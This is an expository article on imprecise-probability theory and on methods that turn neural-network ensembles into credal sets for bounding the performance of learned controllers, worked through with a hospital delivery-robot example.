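# Imprecise probabilities and neural-network ensembles for measuring uncertainty in learned controllers

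## Learned controllers and sets of probabilities

A controller, also called a policy in machine learning, is a function that maps a system's observations to its actions. In a learned controller, this function is a neural network that engineers fit to recorded or simulated experience instead of deriving it from equations of motion. Learned controllers steer cars and drones, move robot arms and regulate industrial plants. They tend to work well in conditions close to their training data, but nobody can predict their behaviour with much confidence in other conditions. The network's output does not distinguish the two cases, since a car's controller outputs a steering angle whether its training data contained thousands of similar examples or none.

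One way to measure how far such a controller can be trusted is to train several networks, the members of an ensemble, for the same task. The method treats the members' differing forecasts as a set of possible probability distributions and gives a lower and an upper bound where other methods give one number. The mathematics comes from the theory of imprecise probabilities, which statisticians and philosophers developed for reasoning from poor evidence in general. The standard books are Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) and *Lower Previsions* (2014) by Matthias Troffaes and Gert de Cooman.

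### The closed loop

Take a small delivery robot that drives down a hospital corridor. Its state at any moment consists of its position, heading and speed, plus the positions of the people and trolleys around it. The controller has no direct access to the state. It receives an observation, here a camera image, and returns an action, here a steering angle and a motor command. The dynamics, meaning the physical rule by which the state changes, turn the present state and the action into the next state. Then the camera takes another image and the cycle starts again. With s for the state, o for the observation and a for the action at time t:

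o(t) = h(s(t)),  a(t) = π(o(t)),  s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t))

Here h is the perception, π the controller and F the dynamics, and both h and F may include random noise.

The controller and the robot running together are called a closed loop because each action changes the next observation. An engineer who tests a network on recorded images and finds only small errors may therefore still know little about how a run will end. A slight steering error moves the camera, so the next image differs a little from anything in the recordings, and the next error is a little larger. After a few seconds, the robot may be somewhere the training data never covered.

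Engineers therefore judge the whole run by a performance score, a single number for how well it went. The score can be the time to the goal, the smallest distance to any obstacle, or a value on a simple scale, such as 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for stopping short and −10 for a collision.

Uncertainty can enter at several points. The dynamics may differ from what the engineers assumed if the floor is wet or the load is heavy. Perception may fail if sunlight from a window washes out the image. Even with good models of both, the score from a given starting position remains uncertain because it depends on everything that happens along the way. A network can instead predict the score directly from the starting conditions, without separate models of the dynamics and perception. This is much simpler, but a low predicted score doesn't show which part of the loop is responsible.

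### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the robot brakes from one metre per second on the linoleum of its home corridor. The friction varies from patch to patch, so the stopping distance varies from run to run. After ten thousand braking tests, the engineers know the spread of stopping distances very well, but the distances still vary. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process and which more data do not remove. Now suppose the hospital opens a wing with polished stone floors, where nobody has tested the robot. The engineers do not know the typical stopping distance there or the spread, but they could learn a good deal from fifty tests. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data can reduce. The boundary between the two kinds depends partly on the equipment. If a sensor measured friction ahead of the wheels, the controller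 could anticipate some of the variation on the linoleum that would otherwise be random.

Control researchers already include both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in their models. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) uses an ensemble to predict how a candidate setting of a safety filter's adjustable parameters will turn out in the current environment. Each member starts training from different random weights and outputs a mean and a covariance. The covariance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between members' predictions represent epistemic uncertainty.

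A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with two coins. One is known to be fair and has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses. The other has an unknown bias and has never been tossed. Symmetry suggests a probability of 0.5 for heads in both cases, despite the difference in evidence. Sets of probabilities can show this difference, because the set for the first coin contains only 0.5, while the set for the second contains every value from 0 to 1. A forecast of "97 per cent success" for a robot has the same defect as the single probability if it is the same on linoleum and stone despite different amounts of evidence for each.

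### Buying and selling prices

Walley built his theory on bets, and the definitions are easiest to follow that way. A gamble is a bounded function that assigns a payoff to every possible outcome, in units whose value to the bettor does not change with the amount. A performance score is a gamble on the outcome of a run, provided the score has a lowest and a highest possible value. (Troffaes and de Cooman extend the theory to unbounded payoffs.)

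Bruno de Finetti's older approach asks a person for a fair price P(f) for a gamble f, at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell. De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda (2008) point out in *Exchangeable lower previsions* that this requires the person, at almost every price, to be ready either to buy or to sell, however little they know. Walley dropped this requirement. In his theory, the lower prevision L(f) is the highest price (strictly, the supremum) the person would pay for f, and the upper prevision U(f) is the lowest price at which they would sell it. Between the two, they may be undecided. Textbooks write L as P with a bar below and U as P with a bar above. When L(f) and U(f) are equal, their shared value is de Finetti's fair price.

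Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, describes a contestant on a television show who draws a ball from an urn. A green ball pays 10,000 euros, a red ball 5,000 and a black ball nothing. If the contestant knows only that the urn holds no black balls, he can safely pay up to 5,000 euros for the draw, but no more, since every ball might be red. He should not sell the draw for less than 10,000 euros, since every ball might be green. These two prices are his lower and upper previsions, and the gap between them comes from his ignorance of the mix of red and green balls.

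Selling f for a price is the same transaction as buying −f for minus that price, so U(f) = −L(−f). This relation is called conjugacy, and because of it, it is enough to study lower previsions. Probabilities of events are a special case. If a gamble pays 1 when an event A happens and 0 otherwise, its lower and upper previsions are the lower and upper probabilities of A, and conjugacy becomes U(A) = 1 − L(not A).

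A list of acceptable prices must at least avoid sure loss, meaning that no combination of purchases at those prices is certain to lose money. Miranda's contestant violates this requirement when he pays 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for a second prize that pays 9,000 for black, 5,000 for red and nothing for green. He spends 10,500 in all, but the two prizes together never pay more than 10,000. In general, for any gambles f₁, …, fₙ and any non-negative weights λ₁, …, λₙ, the sum of the terms λₖ(fₖ − L(fₖ)) must have a supremum of at least zero. With finitely many gambles and outcomes, a computer can check this by linear programming, and *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) covers how to do so efficiently.

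This requirement is weak. As *Convex Imprecise Previsions* notes, it does not even force the lower prevision of a gamble to be at least the gamble's smallest payoff. Coherence is stricter. It requires that the prices a person has accepted for some gambles do not imply a better price for another gamble than the one he states. The contestant now lowers his offer for the second prize to 4,000 and says he will sell that prize only for more than 6,000. No combination of these prices guarantees a loss. But selling the second prize for 5,000 would leave him up 5,000 on green, level on red and down 4,000 on black. He already accepts buying the first prize for 5,000, which would leave him up 5,000, level and down 5,000 on the same colours. The sale is at least as good for every colour, so he is already committed to selling at anything above 5,000, and his stated 6,000 is too high. Correcting it to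 5,000 is an instance of natural extension, which computes the most cautious coherent prices that follow from the ones a person has given.

When the collection of gambles allows adding and scaling, coherence reduces to three conditions, for all gambles f and g and every λ > 0:

- L(f) ≥ inf f (a person should pay at least the smallest possible payoff);
- L(λf) = λL(f) (doubling the stakes doubles the price);
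- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g) (two gambles together are worth at least the sum of their separate prices).

Imprecision affects the third condition, which holds with equality for ordinary expectations. The inequality can be strict for lower previsions because one gamble may offset the risk in the other.

Coherence tests only whether a set of bounds is self-consistent. Miranda treats whether the prices agree with the evidence as a separate question. That question matters more for a controller, because coherent bounds can still be far from the truth.

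### Credal sets

Hardly anybody wants to bet on a delivery robot. What makes the theory usable is a theorem that trades the bets for probability distributions. Levi's term for a closed convex set of distributions, all of which count as possible, is a credal set. By the lower envelope theorem, a lower prevision L is coherent exactly when there is a credal set M such that, for every gamble f,

L(f) = min { E_P(f) : P in M },

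where E_P(f) is the expected value of f under P. The upper prevision is the maximum over the same set. M contains every distribution whose expectations are at least as high as the stated lower previsions, and each coherent lower prevision on all gambles has exactly one such set.

One half of the theorem, that the smallest expected value over a set of distributions meets the three conditions, takes only a few lines to prove. This value cannot fall below the smallest payoff, and it scales with the payoff. The minimum for a sum of two gambles is at least the sum of their separate minima, because the sum must be evaluated under a single distribution, while the separate minima may come from different ones. The converse, that every coherent L arises in this way, is harder to prove. For finitely many outcomes, *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025)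 traces it to Minkowski's hyperplane separation theorem, by which a flat boundary can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it. Here, any distribution outside the set gives some gamble an expected value below the price L assigns to it, and that gamble and its price define the separating boundary.

The theorem also allows an interpretation that doesn't involve betting. Miranda describes it as sensitivity analysis. There is one correct distribution, but the analyst knows only that it lies somewhere in M, and so reports the range of answers across M. An engineer working with a robot is in a similar position. If every distribution in M describes possible runs of the closed loop, and a performance score assigns a number to each run, then the lower prevision of the score is its smallest expectation over M.

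An ensemble gives a finite list of distributions. The list is not convex, but its convex hull has the same lower and upper previsions for every gamble f. The hull consists of all weighted averages w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Because expectation is linear, the expected value of f under such an average is w₁E₁(f) + … + wₙEₙ(f), where Eᵢ(f) is the expected value under Pᵢ. This value always lies between the smallest and largest Eᵢ(f), which are therefore the lower and upper previsions for both the list and the hull. Computing them takes one expectation per member and a comparison.

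Whether the averages belong in the set for other purposes is disputed. Levi held that someone torn between two distributions should also admit their mixtures, because these "have all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* finds his argument for this less than clear, and mixing can also remove independence that both distributions agree on. Suppose one distribution gives each of two faults a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and the faults are independent under both. The equal mixture gives each fault a probability of 1/2, but it gives both together 5/18, where independence would require 1/4. This does not affect bounds on one fixed payoff, but it can affect an analysis that multiplies probabilities along the steps of a run.

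### The contaminated class

A credal set can come from several models, or from a single model by allowing for the possibility that it is wrong. The contaminated class around a known distribution P consists of all mixtures (1 − α)P + αR, where R is any distribution and α lies between 0 and 1. These mixtures can be read as giving weight 1 − α to the model and weight α to an alternative about which nothing is known.

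The lower probability follows at once. Unless the event A is certain to happen, some R gives it probability zero, so

L(A) = (1 − α)P(A) for any event A that is not certain,

and L(A) = 1 when A is certain. For any possible event the upper probability is (1 − α)P(A) + α, since R may put all its weight on A. For a gamble f, the lower prevision is (1 − α)E_P(f) + α inf f: the worst R sits on the worst payoff. The formula for events is a case of a construction in Walley (1999), *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, where a convex function with value zero at zero bends an ordinary probability downwards. Walley remarks that many of the neighbourhoods used in robust statistics have this form.

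Control theory also uses sets of probability distributions. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) designs a controller for the worst distribution in a ball around the distribution of the sampled data. The ball's radius is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If the radius is large enough for the number of samples, the ball provably misses the true distribution with probability at most a chosen ζ. This is an advantage over a credal set chosen without such an argument, because the minimum expected value over a credal set is only guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true expected value if the set contains the true distribution.

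### Three networks and one robot

For example, three networks forecast how a run of the delivery robot will end. The payoff is 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for stopping short and −10 for a collision.

| | Reach goal | Stop short | Collide | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Network 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Network 3 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
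| Average | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.53 |

For the first network, the expected payoff is 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × (−10) = 0.70, and the others are calculated the same way. The credal set is the triangle of distributions with the three forecasts at its corners. Its lower prevision for the payoff is 0.30 and its upper prevision is 0.70. A bettor who accepted this set would buy the robot's payoff at any price below 0.30 and sell it at any price above 0.70, but the set would not commit them to either at prices in between. The average forecast gives an expected payoff of 0.53 (from the unrounded probabilities), which does not show how much the networks disagree.

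Network 2 has the lowest expected payoff, even though Network 3 assigns the goal the lowest probability, 0.70. Nearly all of Network 3's remaining probability is on stopping short, which has a payoff of 0, whereas Network 2 assigns 0.05 to a collision. Because a collision has a payoff of −10, a few hundredths of probability are enough to determine which network ranks last.

Bounds on the events alone carry less information than the set of distributions they come from. Here the bounds are 0.70 to 0.90 for reaching the goal, 0.08 to 0.29 for stopping short, and 0.01 to 0.05 for a collision. These are correct, but the distribution (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) satisfies all of them although no mixture of the three networks produces it, and its expected payoff is 0.20. The distribution (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) also satisfies them and gives 0.80. Someone who received only the event bounds would therefore have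 to widen the payoff interval from 0.30–0.70 to 0.20–0.80. The same difference between 0.20 and 0.30 appears in the third coherence condition. The lower prevision of "1 for the goal" is 0.70, from network 3, and that of "−10 for a collision" is −0.50, from network 2. These add up to 0.20, but the lower prevision of the two payoffs taken together is 0.30, because no single network gives the lowest value for both.

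Walley illustrates this with a football match. A forecaster judges that a win is no more probable than not, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. These judgements define a triangle of distributions. Over this triangle, a bet that pays 1 on a win and −1 on a draw has a lower prevision of 0. If we keep only the upper and lower probabilities of the three results, the lower prevision drops to −1/6, because we lose the judgement that a win is at least as probable as a draw. De Cooman and colleagues show more generally that the language of events is as expressive as the language of gambles only when probabilities are precise. For a controller, the bounds on the score should therefore be computed from the full forecasts, not from a table of event probabilities.

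The contaminated class gives very different results for the same robot. For network 1 alone with α = 0.1, the lower probability of reaching the goal is 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, a modest drop from 0.90. But the upper probability of a collision is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.118, and the lower prevision of the payoff is 0.9 × 0.70 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.37. That is far below the ensemble's 0.30, even though this class excludes network 2's forecast, which would require an α of at least 0.11. The lower prevision falls this far because contamination can put its whole weight on collision, while the ensemble's set extends only as far as its members' forecasts. Which set better describes ignorance depends on the case, and the three forecasts are not enough to decide it. If the true distribution were (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the expected payoff would be −0.40, well below the ensemble's interval. Methods for turning networks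 into a credal set, such as the one in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), differ largely in how far they let the set extend beyond the raw forecasts.

### Why not a distribution over distributions?

A Bayesian statistician could object that if we are uncertain which of the three networks is right, we should put a probability on each of them. With weights μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃, the probability of any event A is μ₁P₁(A) + μ₂P₂(A) + μ₃P₃(A). This is an ordinary probability, so the usual theory of expected utility applies. The weights and separate forecasts can be kept to show the disagreement, and new data can shift the weights by Bayes' rule. *Representing credal imprecision* (2020) connects the debate with Bayesian cognitive science, where models commonly have such layers of probability. Practitioners often use weights in this way without making the philosophical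 argument. In the safety-filter ensemble in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, every member has the weight 1/B, where B is the number of members.

Averaging with equal weights gives the robot an expected payoff of 0.53, so an expected-utility maximiser will treat it exactly like a robot on which all three networks agree at 0.53. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue", because they prefer bets with known odds. The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. No single distribution allows both, and a second-order distribution reduces to a single one when someone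 uses it to choose. If the second-order weights instead affect the decision in some other way that makes the preferences reasonable, the Bayesian has departed from orthodox theory as much as Walley did.

Bayesians can answer that such preferences are a mistake, or that they reflect a sensible suspicion of whoever is offering the bets. They can also say that well-founded probabilities change less when new evidence arrives, so the two coins do differ in their theory, but only in how their probabilities respond to data. This is a fair description of learning, but it does not help an engineer who must approve or refuse a run today.

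Walley replied in his 1991 book that higher-order probabilities only move the problem up a level. Someone who cannot justify an exact probability of collision on a stone floor must now justify exact weights for the networks, on the same thin evidence. The reply has some force in the example, because three networks that differ only in their random initialization give no grounds for preferring one of them, for thinking that each has a one-in-three chance of being correct, or for thinking that any of them is correct. Allowing every possible set of weights brings back the whole triangle and its bounds of 0.30 and 0.70. The disagreement is therefore about whether the evidence singles out one set of weights. It may well do so where engineers have a long record of which network has been right, and then the bounds discard useful information. Walley did not reject second-order models as such. Cattaneo's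 *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning* lists a 1997 model by Walley that puts a possibility measure, which is a kind of upper probability, on the first-order distributions.

The regress is also a problem for sets of probabilities. If an exact probability claims too much, an exact boundary between the distributions inside the set and those outside it may do so too, and one could go on to sets of sets. The encyclopedia's pragmatic answer is to use only as many levels as the problem needs. For the robot, the lower prevision then depends a good deal on how the engineers choose the ensemble's members. Adding a fourth network with a forecast of (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) would reduce it from 0.30 to −0.25, the expected payoff under that forecast.

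## Turning an ensemble of networks into a set of probabilities

How tightly the networks' forecasts bound the delivery robot's payoff depends largely on how the designer makes the networks differ from one another and how far the designer extends the credal set beyond their raw forecasts. Almost every method starts from the same kind of ensemble, which was in common use well before anyone derived credal sets from it.

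### Deep ensembles

Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell introduced the deep ensemble in 2017. Engineers train M networks with the same architecture, data and loss function. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of their training data. Training can end at many settings of the weights that fit the data about equally well, so the M networks become M different functions. These functions give similar outputs where data are plentiful and can differ more where data are sparse, although nothing in the training forces them to.

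Each network in an ensemble of classifiers ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. The ensemble's forecast is the plain average of its members' probabilities, and it is usually better than a single member's. In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) trained VGG16, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Single networks classified 91.8 per cent of the test images correctly, and averaging five networks raised this to 93.5 per cent. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers, fell from 6.4 to 1.5 per cent.

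Averaging discards the disagreement, however, as it did for the robot's three networks. The same happens in regression, where networks predict a quantity instead of a class. There each member outputs the mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² of a normal distribution, and the ensemble reports a single normal distribution with

μ = (1/M) Σ μᵢ,  σ² = (1/M) Σ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ².

Suppose three networks predict a robot's stopping distance with means of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The combined distribution has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.19. If a wall stands 1.3 metres away, the probability of a crash is about 6 per cent under the combined distribution, practically zero under the first network's and 16 per cent under the third's. An engineer who sees only the combined standard deviation cannot tell whether the stopping distance varies that much or whether the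 networks disagree about a distance that varies little.

### Hulls and intervals

The simplest way to preserve the disagreement among ensemble members is to take the convex hull of their forecasts. This requires no new training. The members differ only in their random initialisation, so the method assumes that initialisation is the relevant source of ignorance.

A single outlying network can greatly enlarge the hull. To limit this, Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke proposed credal ensembling in 2025, which ranks the forecasts by their distance from a central one and builds the hull from the closest. For the robot, using Euclidean distance from the average would remove network 3 first. The bounds of 0.30 and 0.70 would stay the same, but only by chance, because network 3's expected payoff of 0.60 lies between those of the other two. The distance treats a difference of 0.01 in the probability of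 a collision the same as a difference of 0.01 in the probability of stopping short, even though the two outcomes affect the payoff differently. In another ensemble, the rule could therefore remove the only network that had detected a danger.

The credal wrapper, which Kaizheng Wang and several co-authors published in 2025, keeps less information. For each class, it records only the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. The credal set contains every distribution whose probabilities all lie within these intervals. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses the term "box credal set" because the intervals form a box. The wrapper also picks one distribution from the box for users who need a single forecast. It gives each class its lower bound plus a fraction β of its interval's width, using the same β for every class and choosing it so that the probabilities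 sum to 1. The robot's lower bounds are 0.70, 0.08 and 0.01, which sum to 0.79, and the interval widths sum to 0.45. So β is 0.21/0.45, or about 0.47, and the single forecast is (0.793, 0.178, 0.029).

For the robot, switching from the hull to intervals widens the payoff bounds from 0.30–0.70 to 0.20–0.80. A short calculation gives the lower prevision over any box. It sets each outcome's probability to its lower bound, then adds the remaining probability, here 0.21, to the worst outcomes first. Adding 0.04 to collision brings it to its upper bound of 0.05, and the other 0.17 goes to stopping short. Adding the 0.21 to the best outcomes first gives the upper prevision.

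In a diagram of all possible forecasts, the hull is a triangle and the box set is a pentagon with slightly more than twice its area. Only two of the pentagon's corners are actual network forecasts. The intervals lose the information about which probabilities go together. In all three forecasts, and therefore in every mixture of them, stopping short is at least three times as probable as a collision. The box also contains (0.87, 0.08, 0.05), where the ratio is only 1.6. An engineer deciding whether to fit a softer bumper would want the hull's upper bound on the probability that a failed run failed through a collision, which is 0.25, rather than the box's, which is 0.38.

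With only two outcomes, the hull and the box are the same set, because one probability determines the other. With any number of outcomes, they give the same bounds on each single outcome, so someone who cares only about the chance of a collision loses nothing by using the box. Every hull lies inside its box, so the box is more cautious, but this is because it discards information, not because there is more doubt about the networks.

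Researchers who work on image classification nevertheless tend to choose the box, partly because it requires less computation. They often summarise a credal set by its highest and lowest Shannon entropy, which is zero when a forecast is certain and largest when all classes are equally probable. Finding the highest entropy over a hull means searching over M weights, and each step involves all M forecasts. Over a box, the size of the ensemble does not affect the search. The other reason is that the box is slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, because it expands more on them than on familiar ones. However, that test depends only on how a method ranks images by uncertainty and does not penalise loose bounds, so it is weak evidence for which set to use for a payoff.

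### Training networks for the purpose

The hull and the wrapper both work on an ordinary ensemble. Credal deep ensembles, which Wang and co-authors introduced in 2024, instead train each network to produce intervals itself. The last layer has twice the usual number of outputs, with a lower and an upper probability for every class. The upper probabilities are trained on every example, and the lower ones only on the examples with the largest errors, normally the worst half of each batch (the small group of examples that a network handles in one training step). In effect, the upper probabilities are trained as if future cases will resemble the data as a whole, and the lower ones as if they will resemble its harder half.

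All members of such an ensemble use the same fraction, so the differences between them again come from random initialisation. The intervals can also be very narrow. On CIFAR-10 test images, they averaged 0.0009 wide for credal deep ensembles, compared with about 0.02 for the credal wrapper.

CreDRO, the method of *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), keeps ordinary networks but gives each one a different degree of pessimism. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over N examples, and this makes sense if future cases come from the same distribution as the data. Distributionally robust training minimises the worst weighted average:

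minimise over θ the maximum over w of (1/N) Σ wₙ ℓₙ(θ), with 0 ≤ wₙ ≤ 1/δ and Σ wₙ = N.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, ℓₙ for the loss on example n, and δ for a fraction between 0 and 1. The maximum has a simple solution: give the weight 1/δ to the share δ of examples with the largest losses, and zero to the rest. In practice the program sorts each batch by loss and trains on the worst part. Member i of the ensemble uses

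δᵢ = δ_G + (1 − δ_G)(i − 1)/(M − 1),

where the designer sets δ_G, by default to 0.5. With five networks and batches of 128 images, the members train on the worst 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 images of each batch. The last of them is an ordinary network. CreDRO then forms intervals from the members' forecasts exactly as the credal wrapper does.

The members now disagree partly because they represent different guesses about distribution shift. This is closer to what a controller's designers worry about, but the formula limits which shifts they can represent. With δ at 0.5, no example can have more than twice its normal weight. If one braking run in twenty took place on wet linoleum, the most pessimistic network trains as if wet floors made up at most a tenth of the runs. Polished stone would have zero weight at every δ if no run took place on it.

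### A threshold on likelihood

In 2025, Löhr, Hofman, Mohr and Hüllermeier instead selected models by relative likelihood, a criterion from classical statistics. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data, and its relative likelihood γ is that probability divided by the highest likelihood of any model under consideration. The credal prediction is the set of forecasts from all models whose γ is at least α, a threshold the user chooses. Raising α shrinks the set, and at α = 1 only the best-fitting model's forecast remains.

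For example, if a robot reaches its goal in 8 of 10 runs and the model is a single success probability p, the best fit is 0.8, and the relative likelihood of any other value is (p/0.8)⁸ × ((1 − p)/0.2)². With α = 0.15, the plausible values run from about 0.50 to 0.96. After 80 successes in 100 runs, the same threshold gives 0.72 to 0.87. The interval narrows because likelihoods multiply over the runs, so the relative likelihood of a poor value of p shrinks as runs accumulate. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink with evidence in this way, but a hull over randomly initialised networks has no comparable rule for narrowing as data are added.

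Nobody can list all the neural networks whose relative likelihood is above the threshold. The method therefore trains a reference network for maximum likelihood, starts the others from varied initial outputs, and stops training each one when its likelihood relative to the reference network's reaches a prescribed value. Any disagreement in the ensemble is then disagreement among models that meet a chosen likelihood threshold. But the ensemble is a small sample from a huge set of plausible models, so its lowest forecast may be well above the lowest in the full set.

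With one unknown parameter and a large amount of data, α = 0.15 corresponds to a confidence interval of roughly 95 per cent. No such simple correspondence holds for a network with millions of weights, and *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* criticises the method for lacking a clear rule for choosing α.

### How the ensembles compare

Researchers cannot observe epistemic uncertainty directly, so they evaluate estimates of it with a proxy task called out-of-distribution detection. They train on one set of images, then check whether the method reports more uncertainty for images from elsewhere than for images from the original set. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen outside image receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen image from the original set, so random guessing scores 50 per cent.

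*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* compares the methods on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The foreign images below are house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100). The scores are AUROC percentages for ensembles of 5 and 20 networks, averaged over three runs. The training times are for 5 networks on one A100 GPU.

| Method | Main source of disagreement | House numbers, 5 / 20 | Other objects, 5 / 20 | Training time |
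|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, averaged | Random initialisation | 92.4 / 94.8 | 89.4 / 90.6 | 6,260 s |
| Credal ensembling (hull) | Random initialisation | 94.0 / 95.5 | 90.1 / 91.4 | 6,260 s |
| Credal wrapper | Random initialisation | 93.8 / 95.7 | 90.4 / 91.6 | 6,260 s |
| Credal deep ensemble | Random initialisation | 93.2 / 94.3 | 89.6 / 91.2 | 6,760 s |
| Relative likelihood | Likelihood threshold | 94.3 / 94.8 | 90.3 / 91.6 | 6,680 s |
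| CreDRO networks, averaged | Data weighting | 95.3 / 95.7 | 90.5 / 91.6 | 6,568 s |
| CreDRO | Data weighting | 96.6 / 97.4 | 91.4 / 92.5 | 6,568 s |

CreDRO has the best score in every column and on the three other sets of foreign images in the comparison, but the margins are small. With five networks, its score on house numbers has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across repetitions, so differences of half a point in that column mean little.

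The deep ensemble and the credal wrapper use identically trained networks and differ only in how they calculate uncertainty. The deep ensemble's score is the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the members' forecasts, whereas the credal methods subtract the lowest entropy in the set from the highest. On CIFAR-100 with 20 networks, switching to the credal score alone adds 1.0 point. CreDRO's training alone also adds 1.0, and both together add 1.9.

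Two details in the same paper cast doubt on whether the weighting produces the second gain. First, the 20th network in a CreDRO ensemble has δ = 1 and should therefore be an ordinary network. If the paper lists the members in training order, this network classifies 95.6 per cent of test images correctly, while the ordinary networks in the credal wrapper's ensemble average 94.3. Second, the choice of δ_G makes almost no difference. At 0.9, where every network trains on at least nine-tenths of each batch, a five-network ensemble scores 96.1 on house numbers. At 1, the method would become the credal wrapper, which scores 93.8. The paper presents this stability as a strength, but it could also mean that the training runs differed in some respect other than the weighting.

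A test with wrong labels gives the weighting better support. After the researchers corrupted 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training labels, CreDRO scored 92.2 on house numbers with five networks. A control version that chose the emphasised examples at random scored 88.7, and the credal wrapper scored 87.4. The networks' average accuracies were much closer in this experiment, at 90.3, 89.6 and 89.6 per cent.

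Only one of the tests involves the kind of shift that a deployed system would meet. The researchers trained five-network ensembles to recognise tumours in about 383,000 image tiles of lymph-node tissue from three Dutch medical centres, then tested them on 256,000 tiles from two other centres with different scanners. If an uncertainty estimate is useful, the classifier should become more accurate when it sets aside the most uncertain tiles. CreDRO did best by this measure. The credal deep ensemble became less accurate as it set aside more tiles, so its intervals were misleading under the kind of shift its lower bounds were trained to handle. Because the task has only two classes, the hull and the box would have given identical results.

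The credal constructions add at most 8 per cent to the training time of an ordinary ensemble. After training, the slow step is calculating the entropies. This took 116 seconds for CreDRO and 308 seconds for the hull, on test images that the five networks had processed in under 2 seconds. A control engineer can avoid most of this computation, because bounding the expected value of a given payoff requires no search over entropies.

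### Working from one network

The ensemble takes the most computation, since five networks need five training runs and five calculations for every decision. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) keeps the likelihood threshold but drops the additional networks. Its method starts with one trained network, adds a constant t to the logit of one class, and recalculates all the probabilities. A positive t raises that class's probability on every input, and a negative t lowers it. Either change makes the training data less probable overall. The method finds the largest and smallest t at which the relative likelihood is still at least α, then uses them to calculate the class's upper and lower probabilities for any new input. It repeats this for each class, and the resulting intervals form a box.

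The calculation takes little compute because the log-likelihood is a concave function of t, so the permitted values form a single interval whose endpoints a standard solver can find. For each α, K classes require finding 2K endpoints, or 20 for CIFAR-10, and the network needs no retraining. Hofman and colleagues also analyse a version that shifts all the logits at once. Its upper bounds remain easy to compute, but its lower bounds are harder because they require minimising a concave function, which may involve checking many corners of the permitted region. The experiments therefore use the one-class version, which explores fewer alternatives and so can make the intervals narrower but not wider.

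Suppose a network forecasts 0.8 every time for the robot with 8 successes in 10 runs. The permitted shifts then give an interval from 0.50 to 0.96, as before. If the same network forecasts 0.99 on a stone floor, the interval becomes 0.96 to 0.998, because the shifts are the same constants for every input. The bounds for a class depend only on the probability that the network gives it, so any two inputs with the same forecast receive the same credal set. Decalibration can therefore show more uncertainty on an unfamiliar input only if the network's own forecast becomes less extreme there. An ensemble's members may at least give different confident forecasts on such an input.

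Hofman and colleagues tested the credal sets directly on data in which many people had labelled each item. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and ChaosNLI has 100 for each pair of sentences, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. They treated the spread of the labels as the true distribution and measured coverage as the share of items whose credal set contained it. They compared decalibration with methods that use ensembles of up to 20 networks. Decalibration did at least as well as relative-likelihood ensembles at high coverage on the images, and about as well on the sentences. It could also reach almost any balance between coverage and width through the choice of α, while several of the other methods stayed at low coverage. The ensembles were slightly better at detecting foreign images but required training around ten networks.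 When retraining an image classifier is impractical, decalibration may be the only practical choice among these methods. Hofman and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a large model that matches images to text. CLIP's original training data were unavailable, so they measured likelihood on the CIFAR-10 training images instead. The plausibility of a forecast is therefore relative to those images, not to the data CLIP was trained on.

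Distillation compresses a full ensemble into a single network. In the version by Wang and colleagues, five trained networks act as teachers, and the credal wrapper turns their forecasts into intervals. A student network then learns to reproduce the wrapper's single forecast, the width of each interval, and the fraction β. This takes 2C + 1 outputs for C classes. The robot's student would have seven, with targets of (0.793, 0.178, 0.029) for the forecast, (0.20, 0.21, 0.04) for the widths, and 0.47 for β. The loss adds a cross-entropy term for the forecast, the usual penalty for classifiers, to the squared errors of the widths and of β. The student rebuilds the lower and upper bounds from its outputs.

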